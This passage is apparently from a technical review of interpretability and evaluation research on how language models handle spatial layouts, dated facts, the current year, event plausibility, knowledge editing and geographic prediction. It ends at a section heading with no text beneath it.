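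Accuracy alone was misleading, so the researchers also paired each question with its opposite and measured consistency, the share of pairs in which a model answered both questions correctly. On yes/no questions, guessing at random gives 50% accuracy and 25% consistency, while always saying "yes" gives 50% and 0%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55% and 26%, barely better than random guessing. Qwen3 1.7B scored 49% and 0.3%, so it must have given the same answer to both questions in almost every pair. With three wards to choose from, Llama did much better, with 72% accuracy and 49% consistency.

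Letting the models reason before answering had mixed results, though Radouane and colleagues conclude that it was largely ineffective. It lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions for seven of the eight models, but on yes/no questions it raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 48% to 62% and its consistency from 11% to 41%.

Some of the errors about distance occur because the models and the benchmark use different cutoffs for "close". The benchmark counts two wards as close if they are within 47.76 kilometres of each other. From the models' yes/no answers, the researchers estimated that six of the eight use a cutoff between 17 and 32 kilometres. Scoring Llama by its own cutoff of about 17 kilometres raised its accuracy on these questions from 62% to 70%.

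The researchers then looked for three properties that they think any real concept should have. The first is abstraction, meaning that north and west, for example, both count as directions. They trained a linear probe on each model's activations to classify questions as being about direction, distance, borders or some combination of these. The probe was more than 99.9% accurate for Llama and Qwen, but it could have achieved this just by recognising words in the questions, such as "west" and "far". When the researchers trained the probe on some relation words, such as "north" and "south", and tested it on others, such as "east" and "west", it was still 80 to 83% accurate. That is better evidence of a shared category, though "north" and "east" also occur in similar sentences, and static word vectors might do as well. The three Mistral models did far worse on every version of the test.

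The second property is composition. In Llama and Qwen, the activation for a compound question, such as whether one ward is both west of another and far from it, was close to the sum of the activations for its two parts. But the researchers averaged activations over all tokens, and the compound question contains the words of both parts, so some similarity is inevitable.

The third is grounding, which here means connecting words with measurements. The researchers added the coordinates, distance, bearing and definition of "close" to the prompt, so a model could answer a distance question by comparing two numbers. Yes/no accuracy still stayed around 50%, and the largest average improvement for any model was about two percentage points. Missing geographic knowledge can't explain this failure, because the prompt supplied everything the model needed. At least part of these small models' trouble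 with relative location is therefore in using the numbers.

### Layouts described in a prompt

When the prompt gives all the positions, a question tests whether the model can follow a spatial description, not the geography it learned in training. A model can correctly answer that Cork is south of Dublin and still fail to follow a description of three boxes on a table, or the reverse. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, studied only the ability to follow descriptions, using invented objects so that stored facts would be of little help.

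Three tasks each test one basic operation of spatial reasoning. In the first, a model must combine relations, such as working out where A is relative to C when A is left of B and B is above C. In the second, it reads a series of turns and must work out which way a person ends up facing. In the third, it must find the final position from a starting point and a list of moves, rotations and reflections. The models had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning.

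In English, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49% on relations, 28% on turns and 62% on final positions. Linear probes on the middle layers could partly recover the relative positions of objects and the final coordinates, with $R^2$ values of 0.37 and 0.40, but recovered nothing about the direction a person was facing. Many errors on final positions were arithmetic mistakes.

Probes decoded the positions almost as well from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored only 4% and 2% on the same tasks, as from a model that often answered correctly. The $R^2$ values for Llama were 0.38 and 0.39. Its task scores are well below chance, so it may have failed to answer in the required format.

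An and colleagues also patched in activations from a different set of moves, which shifted the model's answers towards the destination of those moves, mainly in layers 14 to 18. Removing the most important spatial features from a sparse autoencoder reduced accuracy on final positions by 14.5%. It reduced accuracy on turns by 29%, but this drop is hard to interpret because the models were already close to guessing on that task.

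Only 12 to 18% of the spatial features overlapped between tasks. If the models placed objects in a single internal space, one would expect more overlap, although Bhalla's results suggest that an autoencoder might split even a shared space into different features. The tasks included no real places, so they can't show whether a model represents "Cork is south of Dublin" the same way when it reads the fact in a prompt as when it recalls it.

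## Facts that change from year to year

Unlike Berlin's latitude, the chancellor of Germany changes over time. Angela Merkel was chancellor from 22 November 2005 to 8 December 2021, so the sentence "The chancellor of Germany is Angela Merkel" was true only between those dates. "Merkel became chancellor in November 2005" gives the date of an event and has remained true ever since. Probes for a historical figure's year of death deal only with dates of events. To answer a question about who holds an office, a model needs the dates of each holder's term and a year to compare them with.

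### Training on text without dates

Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid in news articles from 2012 and for Juventus in articles from 2019. Ordinary training mixes such articles together, usually without their dates. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) describes three problems this can cause. A model may average the conflicting statements and give every answer a low probability. It may forget periods that its training text covers thinly. It may also be too confident about the future, where Alaska's governor is harder to predict than its capital.

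To measure these problems, they built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries about facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. They then trained three versions of T5, a model with 737 million parameters, on news from 2010 to 2018. The first was trained on the text without dates, and the second on text with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each passage. The third consisted of nine separate models, one for each year.

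The prefix helped slightly on queries about 2010 to 2018. The version with prefixes had an F1 score of 29.6 out of 100, compared with 28.1 for the undated version and 28.5 for the yearly models. F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the right one. The undated model did better than the yearly models on long-lasting answers and worse on those that held for less than five years, which is better evidence of averaging than the overall scores.

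### Heads that appear only for dated facts

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) searched inside trained models, mainly the chat version of Llama-2-7B, for the parts that connect a year to the right answer. They used facts that change over time, such as David Beckham's club, the president of South Korea, the chief executive of Chrysler and the US defence budget, each for 1999, 2004 and 2009. They also used facts that stay the same, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh, the number of sides of a shape and the values of Roman numerals.

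For each kind of fact they extracted a circuit of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them. The importance of a connection $e$ for subject $s$, relation $r$ and year $T$, with the right answer $o$, is

$$S(e, T) = \log p(o \mid s, r, T) - \log p_{-e}(o \mid s, r, T),$$

where $p_{-e}$ is the model's probability with that connection switched off. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated the scores from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part. They contrasted each right answer with one that is right for a different year, and dropped connections that scored below 0.1.

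They also measured how well a circuit works without the rest of the model. If the full model's performance is $B$ and the circuit's is $P$, with both positive and $P$ smaller, the circuit scores

$$100\, e^{-(B-P)/B}.$$

The circuits scored an average of 55 for dated facts and 67 for undated ones. A circuit that scores 55 has lost about 60% of the full model's performance, so these circuits leave out much of the computation.

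Most MLPs appeared in both the dated and the undated circuits. Two of Llama-2's 1,024 attention heads, a15.h0 (head 0 in layer 15) and a18.h3, appeared in almost every dated circuit and in none of the undated ones. Both heads attend strongly to the year and the subject. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads, and they found one in each of two other chat models, a17.h15 in Qwen1.5-7B and a10.h13 in Phi-3-mini.

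When the researchers loosened their criteria to accept heads that appeared in only 70 to 80% of the dated circuits, they found several more in Llama-2, including a0.h15, a20.h17 and a31.h25. They call these backup temporal heads. Backup heads are normally ones that take over when the main heads fail, but the researchers identified these only by how often they appeared. No head was exclusive to undated facts. For defence budgets in Phi-3, the researchers had to lower the threshold for connections by at least 30%, and even then the circuits averaged two or three components joined by one connection.

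The comparison is also limited because the undated prompts contain no year, so a head that responds to years would drop out of their circuits whatever its role. The Roman numerals and shapes rule out a head that responds to numbers in general, but a stricter control would put a year before an undated fact, as in "In 1999, the inside of a kiwi was".

### Switching the heads off

Park and colleagues then set the output of the temporal heads to zero. For dated and undated facts, they measured the average probability of the right answer among a list of candidates, such as all the presidents in the period. For general questions, they used the F1 score on TriviaQA, a standard quiz dataset.

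| Model | Heads switched off | Dated facts (%) | Undated facts (%) | General questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | a15.h0, a18.h3 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | a17.h15 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | a10.h13 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The loss is mostly confined to dated facts, but small and uneven. In Phi-3, nearly all of the loss is on defence budgets, where the average probability of the right answer fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. Across the other six categories, it fell by an average of 0.7 points. In Llama-2, the biggest loss was on each year's highest-grossing film, where the probability fell from 23.1% to 9.4%, about what guessing among eleven years' films would give. For presidents, it fell only from 80.7% to 75.6%, so most of Llama-2's ability to match presidents to years doesn't depend on these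 two heads.

Before any heads were switched off, Llama-2 scored 10 to 11% on national income and inflation, which is close to guessing, so those scores could not fall much. The paper gives no figures for switching off randomly chosen heads, so it is hard to judge how unusual a loss of three or four points is.

### Indirect dates and edited answers

To test whether temporal heads respond only to digits, Park and colleagues replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", and "In 1999" with a similar phrase about the Champions League final in Barcelona. The same heads appeared in the circuits, though less strongly and sometimes below the usual threshold. Park and colleagues conclude that the heads encode time more broadly than as a number. The evidence is a handful of examples, but it counts against the heads being simple digit detectors.

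They also tried to correct wrong answers. They recorded a head's value vector, the information it can pass on from a token, at the year in several prompts, such as one about South Korea's president in 2009. They then added the average of these vectors at the year in a prompt the model had answered wrongly. With a18.h3, Llama-2's answer for the president of Russia in 2009 changed from Vladimir Putin to the correct one, Dmitry Medvedev. Of all the heads in the model, a18.h3 corrected answers most often, and the backup head a20.h17 was also near the top. In Qwen1.5, editing also worked best with the temporal head, but editing had little effect in Phi-3.

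### Carrying the year or storing the fact

These results fit two mechanisms. A temporal head could store the fact that Medvedev was president of Russia in 2009, or it could carry "2009" to where other components use it to find the name. Switching the head off would damage dated answers in either case.

Swapping the head's output between prompts could show whether the head carries the year or stores facts. Suppose its output from a prompt about South Korea's president in 2009 is inserted into a prompt about Russia's president in 2004. The answer should change from Putin to Medvedev if the head carries the year, but to South Korea's president or nothing useful if it stores facts.

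The editing experiment comes close to this test, and its result supports the view that the year is carried. The year came at the start of the prompt, and a token can't attend to later ones, so the value vector at "2009" contained nothing about South Korea or Russia. Medvedev's name must have come from elsewhere in the model. But the edit added the same year that was already in the prompt, so it only strengthened an existing signal.

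*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It used TempLAMA prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Blocking attention to the year at different places showed that the year affects the answer in two main ways. The subject's tokens attend to it in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt attends to it directly from the middle layers on. The two effects are roughly additive and together account for 69 to 90% of the year's influence.

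To test the direct route, Niwa and colleagues isolated what the last token's attention heads took from the year in one run, say 2020, and added it to a run with 2010. This moved the model's preference 37 to 49% of the way from the 2010 answer to the 2020 one. When they held the last token's MLPs fixed, the preference moved at most 1% of the way. So on this route, the heads carry the year to the last token, and the MLPs there turn it into a preference for a name.

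By the end of the subject's name, the model has already combined the person with the year. For example, copying the activation at "Ronaldo" from the 2020 prompt into the 2010 prompt should favour Juventus over Real Madrid without affecting his other clubs, and copies across the dataset had this selective effect. A general shift towards 2020, estimated from other subjects, had at most about a quarter of the effect.

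Niwa and colleagues chose the heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the year, and removed what those heads took from the subject. This changed only 2 to 5% of answers, compared with 8 to 12% for random heads and 52 to 67% for heads sensitive to the relation. The result seems to contradict Park and colleagues, but it doesn't test the role they propose, because the ablation left in place whatever the heads took from the year itself.

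Other attempts to find temporal heads or trace the year have had mixed results. Park and colleagues found two candidates in Llama-3-8B, a18.h15 and a23.h26, although their method did not fully support that model's design. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) applied the method to Gemma 2 2B and found temporal heads much earlier, in layers 0, 2 and 7. They then split the MLPs into features and found 31 that were active for every year they tested, with labels such as "four-digit numbers representing years". Reversing these features reduced the F1 score on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, while reversing 31 other features reduced it to 0.74. Strengthening the features for one particular year had a weak effect on questions that didn't mention a year.

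Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, patched activations in six chat models. In Llama-2 and Mistral, copying the activation at the subject could restore nearly the whole answer for a given year. In Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and two Gemma models it restored about 1%, and only copying the last token's activation worked. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that the chat format is responsible, because in the newer models it puts several extra tokens between the question and the answer. This could explain why Niwa and colleagues found a strong effect at the subject in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, since the models they tested did not use that format. How information about a year moves through a model may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

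### Older and newer answers in the same model

A model can give an outdated answer to a question that doesn't mention a year, even though it has learned the newer answer. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, 2026) tested four models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of state, chief executives and football coaches. They counted a conflict when a model ranked the older name higher for a plain question but the newer name higher when the question began with "As of" and a suitable year. Among the facts for which the newer name was reasonably likely when the question included a date, 4 to 10% were conflicts, depending on the model.

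In these cases, putting "In" and the year before the plain question made the models give the newer name 61 to 81% of the time. This result is less impressive because the researchers had selected cases in which a similar phrase already worked. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact succeeded only 15 to 42% of the time, perhaps partly because the models had not been trained to follow instructions. They may also have lacked reliable information about which year was current.

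Hossain and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the dated question into the plain one. At the best layer, which was always in the upper part of the network, this changed the preferred name in 72 to 85% of cases. *Where Knowledge Collides* also traces conflicts to the last few layers, using invented biographies that contain contradictory facts. By then the last token's activation may largely encode the answer, so copying it shows where the answer is available, but the choice between the two names could have happened earlier. Hossain and colleagues also shifted activations along one direction, the average difference that a date makes. This recovered the newer name in 29 to 62% of cases, against 18 to 31% for a random direction of the same size. In Mistral the two rates were only five points apart, at 29% and 24%.

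Detecting an outdated answer from the activations alone would be useful, but Hossain and colleagues' probe for conflicts did little better than chance. Elbadry and colleagues had much more success predicting whether an office-holder had changed since the model's training cutoff. Their probes gave a changed fact a higher score than an unchanged one 80 to 93% of the time. A model can't have read about changes after its cutoff, so the probes must rely on clues such as how often the holder of a post changes. On most of the questions, the rate of past changes alone gave 71%, compared with the probe's 91%, so the activations contain other clues too, though it is unclear which.

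A model could also sort conflicting statements by when it learned them. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people, one set after another, with a meaningless name for each person. A probe could then tell people in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names the probe had not seen. But training order may not match the order in which statements were written. If a model is trained on a 2019 article after a 2024 one, it learns the older statement later. The experiment included no conflicting facts, so it can't show whether a model uses this signal to choose between them.

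### What year it is now

To answer "Who is the chancellor of Germany?", a model also needs the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year models treat as the present in two ways. First, they gave a model the words "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and found the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" was more likely than "was" or "were". Across 13 models without chat training, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. Second, they asked models what year it is. Before chat training, two versions of the open model OLMo 2 gave scattered answers, averaging between 2011 and 2016. After chat training, both consistently answered 2023, the year their training data ended.

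The two measures agree after chat training but seem to rest on different mechanisms. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers could switch the tense by changing a single direction in the activation at the year's last token. They found no consistent location for the stated year, which depended on different tokens and layers when they reworded the question.

OLMo 2 may have learned to associate each year with a tense without representing any year as "now". Counting which verbs follow phrases like "In 2015 there" in samples of its training text gave nearly the same turning points as the model, 2020 in the first stage of training and 2024 in the second.

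When developers try to update a model by putting the date in its instructions, its use of tense may not change to match. After suitable training, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model stated the year it had been given in 94.6% of 351 tests, but its tense changed at the right year in only 1.7%. The figures for the largest Qwen3.5 model tested, with 27 billion parameters, were 100% and 53%. Editing the weights moved the tense to within six years of the target in all eight attempts, but the model still gave the year as 2022 or 2023. A model with a 2023 cutoff may therefore correctly state that it is 2026 and still write about 2025 in the future tense.

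## What is known about events

An event, such as a change of chancellor in Germany, has participants in particular roles, an action, a place and a time. It also has consequences and an order, both among its own stages (perhaps an election, then weeks of talks and a vote in parliament) and relative to other events. A model that knows about an event should be able to answer questions on all of these, including some that no sentence in its training text answers directly. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for the dates of headlines covered only time.

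A subject-relation-object triple, the usual form of a fact in research on recall, can't record everything about an event. In *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the invented example of Lionel Messi transferring from Inter Miami to Inter Milan. The triple (Lionel Messi, member of, Inter Milan) records the outcome but omits the date and the club he left. It would be the same if he had played in Milan since childhood. It also omits the transfer's effects, which are that Messi now plays in Italy's Serie A, Inter Miami no longer has him as captain, and Milan will probably sell more tickets.

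A database can avoid part of this problem by giving the transfer its own entry and linking it to the player, both clubs and the date. But someone still has to work out the consequences, because they depend on other facts, such as which league Milan plays in.

### Impossible and unlikely events

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, used a narrower definition from linguistics, in which an event is a single action and the participants in it. They asked whether models learn which events are plausible just by learning to predict words. To find out, they compared the probabilities that models give to pairs of sentences. For a model that reads from left to right, the score of a sentence $s$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

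$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

The five models were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT, which was the largest, with 30 billion parameters. BERT and RoBERTa fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so the researchers adapted the score for them. A model passed a pair if it gave the plausible sentence the higher score, so guessing would pass half the pairs. People rated the same sentences for plausibility, and the researchers applied the same test to their average ratings.

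| Example pair | Pairs | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 128 | 100% | 93–98% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 129 | 95% | 74–84% |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 395 | 99% | 86–93% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | 38 | 100% | 79–89% |

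The models nearly always identified impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, but were less reliable on merely unlikely ones. The actor pairs show that the difficulty doesn't come only from having two people in the sentence. Larger models did better on the nanny pairs, though even MPT did much worse than people.

Much simpler methods can detect most of the impossible events. One baseline combined static word vectors with counts of which words occur with which verbs. It got 90% of the laptop pairs right but did no better than guessing on the nanny pairs. Similarly, Barenholtz found that word vectors were much better at separating broad regions than at ordering places within a country.

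The models' scores also depended on word choice, as well as plausibility. Across the main set, the scores of a plausible sentence and its swapped version correlated at 0.57 to 0.95, depending on the model and the type of pair, because both versions contain the same common or rare words. Human ratings of the two versions were not positively correlated. When the researchers replaced the words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", human ratings of the old and new sentences correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56.

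Some of the errors are hard to justify. Four of the five models rated a trainee teaching a craftsman as more likely than the reverse. Other errors are reasonable, since people also disagreed with the official answer that an orderly is more likely to assist a dentist than the reverse.

Kauf and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate plausible from implausible sentences. On the laptop pairs, probes on late layers did as well as classifiers trained on the human ratings, but on the nanny pairs they generally did worse than those classifiers. A probe trained on the laptop pairs also did worse when tested on the nanny pairs. It may only have learned to detect sentences in which an object does something that only a person can do.

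### The guest and the medication

In nearly all these pairs, the correct sentence describes a typical event, so a model could pass by preferring what usually happens, without distinguishing the possible from the impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separated unusual events from impossible ones by changing one word in sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "patient" or "guest" makes the event unusual but possible, while "medication" or "stamp" makes it impossible. "Patient" and "medication" are also closely related to the rest of the sentence, unlike "guest" and "stamp".

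One study tested 40 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters and no chat training, on 154 English sentence pairs for each comparison. A model was correct on a pair if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

| Possible word | Impossible word | Llama 3.1 8B | All 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 96–100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% | 86–98% |
| patient | stamp | 97% | 87–99% |
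| patient | medication | 79% | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 79% | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 31% | 17–43% |

In the last comparison, every model preferred the impossible sentence in more than half of the pairs. Results were similar in Mandarin, where 25 models scored between 22% and 50% on 57 pairs. BLOOM 1.7B had the highest English score and the lowest Mandarin score, so the ranking of individual models probably means little.

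In the Pythia family, accuracy on pairs like "doctor" and "medication" rose from 61% in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, to 92% in the largest, with 12 billion. Accuracy on pairs like "guest" and "medication" did not improve with size, at 30% in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. The largest model scored 46% on these pairs before any training, so training made it more likely to choose the related word.

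Common words also had an advantage, but the effects of relatedness and typicality remained when Michaelov and colleagues accounted for word frequency. Their test covers only one type of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living being can do. It doesn't include events that break physical laws or happen in an impossible order. The models they tested are also far smaller than the best current ones.

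### What a sentence probability measures

Researchers compare probabilities because any language model can produce them, including one that is too small to answer questions or hasn't learned to follow instructions. But the "guest" and "medication" sentences are identical up to the last word. If $c$ is their shared beginning, the difference between their scores is

$$\log P(s_1) - \log P(s_2) = \log \frac{P(\text{guest.} \mid c)}{P(\text{medication.} \mid c)} .$$

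The test therefore has the model choose between two next words. A model may choose "medication" because the word is common in text about diseases, even if its activations also contain the information that a medication can't discover anything. A wrong choice doesn't show that the model lacks this information, and it might answer correctly if asked directly. Choosing "doctor" is also only weak evidence that the model represents who discovered what, since the word is associated with "cure" anyway.

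The probabilities also don't show which parts of a model produced the preference. Activation patching could test whether the verb matters. A researcher could copy the activation at "discovered" into a sentence about where the cure was kept, and see whether all words for people, including "guest", become more likely. If only "doctor" and "scientist" became more likely, the model would probably be relying on associations with medicine.

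Such tests can also show that a model ignores the order of events. For example, Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 dated the start of a war after its end. Steering, as in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, can extend these tests from single sentences to stories.

### Where one event ends and the next begins

A story's events extend over many tokens, but a standard sparse autoencoder encodes each token's activation separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this makes it a poor tool for studying events. Training simply adds up the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty token by token. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to looking for the most probable codes $z_1, \dots, z_T$ for $T$ tokens under the prior assumption

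$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)} .$$

Here $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The right-hand side is a product with one factor per token, so the codes are independent, and knowing which features are active at one token doesn't help predict which are active at the next. The prior is also the same at every position, which implies about as many active features at the start of a story as at the end.

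Lubana and colleagues found that a combination of the preceding 500 activations can explain up to 80% of the variance in a language model's activation. For comparison, 500 random directions would be expected to capture about 22% of a vector with 2,304 entries, the size used in Gemma 2 2B. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew over the course of a text.

An autoencoder with an independent prior can activate the same feature on fifty tokens in a row, but the prior doesn't favour this. An autoencoder that is allowed few features per token may also split a smooth curve into pieces, a problem that Bhalla and colleagues studied with years and colours.

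The proposed alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation $h_t$ at each token into two parts, which share one matrix $D$ of feature directions:

$$h_t \approx D z^{\text{predictable}}_t + D z^{\text{novel}}_t .$$

An attention step computes the predictable part of each activation as a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. A sparse autoencoder then encodes the remaining, novel part. The method assumes that only the novel part is independent from token to token, and the predictable part can use many features at once. In Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as standard autoencoders.

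To test whether the predictable part follows events, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear event boundaries. They measured the cosine similarity between the codes of pairs of tokens in each story. The predictable codes were much more similar for tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events. For the novel codes and the standard autoencoders' codes, similarity was generally low whether or not the tokens were in the same event. On a set of simple children's stories, clustering the predictable codes roughly recovered the events, while clustering the standard codes mostly grouped repeated words, such as "and".

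The method itself produces some of this similarity. Neighbouring tokens average over nearly the same earlier text, so their predictable codes should be alike even in a passage with no events, and two tokens in the same event are usually closer together than two in different events. A fairer test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, with and without an event boundary between them. The similarity maps show distinct blocks, which averaging alone wouldn't obviously produce. But a new event often brings a new place and new vocabulary, so the blocks could reflect changes of topic.

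Finding a boundary is only a small part of understanding a story. If a story begins with a funeral and then goes back to the murder, the blocks may separate the two scenes, but they don't show that the murder came first or caused the funeral. The story experiments also didn't change the codes to see whether the model uses them. The researchers tried this on a different task, in which Gemma had to learn from a long list of words which ones can follow each other. Editing the predictable part changed the model's predictions as expected for four of nine words. The researchers leave larger causal tests to future work.

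### Adding one event to a model

Knowledge editing tests more directly whether a model works out the consequences of an event. Researchers give a trained model a new event, either by changing the model's weights or by supplying a description, and check which of its answers change. The main difficulty is deciding which answers should change.

*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) analyses editing a model's facts as a problem in logic. Suppose an edit says that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. If the model keeps its belief that Tokyo is in Japan, the tower must now be in Japan. If it keeps its belief that the tower is in France, Tokyo must be in France. Keeping both beliefs leads to a contradiction, and the edit alone doesn't settle which one to keep. The researchers call the beliefs that stay fixed the deduction anchor. A description of workers dismantling the tower and shipping it to Japan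 makes the intended anchor much clearer.

The researchers built a benchmark by having GPT-3.5 write event descriptions for existing edits, with five questions for each, including one that the description leaves undecided. They then edited Llama-2-7B-chat and used an automatic evaluator to score how consistent its answers were with the event, from 0 to 1. On questions that the event settles, the unedited model scored 0.35. The researchers also split each event into triples and edited the model with ROME and MEMIT, two methods that change weights at sites thought to store a fact. The edited models scored 0.34. The model scored 0.74 with the description in its prompt, but only 0.50 when the prompt contained 59 descriptions.

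Liu and colleagues proposed a method in which the model writes questions about an event, answers them with the event's description in view, and then trains on the results. The model also learns to recite the event before answering. The method scored 0.52 with both one event and 100. It was poor at recognising questions that the event left open, and only about 30% of its "I don't know" answers were to such questions.

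Peng and colleagues' benchmark, ELKEN, has 1,515 invented events. For events that change definite facts, the researchers wrote templates for 16 types, such as a player's transfer, and three annotators worked out which facts each type changes. Other questions are about likely trends, such as ticket sales.

GPT-4 did best when the event was in its prompt. It answered 73.5% of the factual questions correctly, but it got all the factual questions right for only 39.0% of events, and all the factual and trend questions right for only 29.2%. Three smaller models fine-tuned on the event descriptions answered only 2 to 5% of the factual questions correctly.

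GPT-4 did worse when an event made the answer unknown, as with the captain of Inter Miami. It got 64% of these questions right, compared with 80% of those with a known answer. It also struggled with questions that need a second fact, such as Inter Milan's league. It answered only 62% of these correctly, although it could supply the second fact 96% of the time when asked for it. Most of these errors therefore came from failing to connect the event to what the model already knew.

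The prompt also changed answers to factual questions that the event didn't affect. GPT-4 gave the same answer as before to only 57% of them. The score required an exact match, so some of the changes may be in wording alone.

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) used ELKEN to test methods that edit a model's weights, on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the methods did poorly after a single event and failed almost completely when the researchers added events one after another. AlphaEdit, which had worked fairly well on a long series of simple facts, did much worse on events. The best results in nearly every setting came from a method that leaves the weights unchanged, stores the new information as text and retrieves it when needed, though it answers more slowly.

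Ren and colleagues hypothesize that the failures come partly from the geometry of activations, which vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. A shift of 0.01 is negligible where activations typically vary by 10, but it is ten times the normal variation where they vary by 0.001. A small edit to the weights could therefore badly distort activations along directions where they normally vary little, and repeated edits would add to the damage. Larger distortions went with worse results for several methods, but not for AlphaEdit. The hypothesis applies to any edit, so it can't explain why events are harder to edit than single facts.

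Other researchers edit whole passages instead of triples. *AnyEdit* (2025) uses *UnKEBench*, which contains 1,000 counterfactual texts. A passage can include an event's participants, place and order, but a model that can repeat the passage may still fail to infer what else has changed. Even edits to simple facts can fail in reasoning models. In some of the cases that Ren and colleagues examined, an edit changed the next token, but the model then reasoned its way back to the old answer.

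## Predicting local conditions from coordinates

A model recalls a capital, an office-holder or an event from a name in the prompt, but most points on a map have no name. One example is the point at 52.00° north, 8.50° west, about 11 kilometres north of Cork. Someone might ask a model for the population density there, the temperature in July or the type of rock underneath. The training text probably doesn't give the population density at those coordinates.

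A model can't directly recall local conditions from coordinates the way it recalls facts about a named entity. In Geva and colleagues' account, early layers add associations at the last token of a subject. A model can't have learned such associations for every pair of coordinates. The digits are also a poor guide to distance. Latitudes 39.99 and 40.01 are about two kilometres apart but start with different digits, while 40.01 and 48.01 differ in only one digit and are nearly 900 kilometres apart. A model could work out that a point is near Cork and then recall what it knows about Cork, or it could estimate a value from what it has learned about the surrounding coordinates.

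### Adding a map to the prompt

Research on predicting local conditions from coordinates largely began with *GeoLLM* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first gave GPT-3.5 only a pair of coordinates and the name of a quantity to rate from 0.0 to 9.9. The ratings were inaccurate even after fine-tuning. For a point in midtown Manhattan, the model rated population density at 5.2, when the correct answer was 9.0.

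They then added to the prompt the location's address, from the neighbourhood up to the country, and the ten nearest named places, with the distance and direction of each, such as Columbus Circle 0.7 kilometres to the north. Both came from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. With this longer prompt, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 gave Manhattan the correct value of 9.0.

The nine tasks included population density worldwide, household wealth and women's education in 48 countries, and incomes and home values in US ZIP code areas. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 100 to 10,000 examples and scored its predictions by $r^2$, the squared correlation with the true values. Unlike $R^2$, this measure doesn't penalise predictions that are all too high or too low by the same amount. To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, they removed them one at a time and fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples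 of population density:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Without coordinates | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Without address | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Without nearby places | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Coordinates only | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The coordinates added almost nothing once place names were included. GeoLLM therefore works mainly by turning a question about a point into one about named places.

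A model could also infer part of the answer from the map data alone. All ten places near the Manhattan point are within 1.4 kilometres, while the closest place in a prompt from rural Nigeria is 4.7 kilometres away. Manvi and colleagues tested for this by giving the same information to simpler methods without a large language model. On population density, a standard prediction method using the coordinates, distances and directions had an $r^2$ of 0.32, and adding text features from the small language model BERT to a similar method raised this to 0.42. Averaging the five nearest training points gave only 0.11. Across all tasks, GPT-3.5 improved on such baselines by 70%. It also beat a method based on satellite images of lights at night, which had an $r^2$ of 0.62 on population density. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 had learned a lot about the named places before fine-tuning.

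### Bare coordinates without fine-tuning

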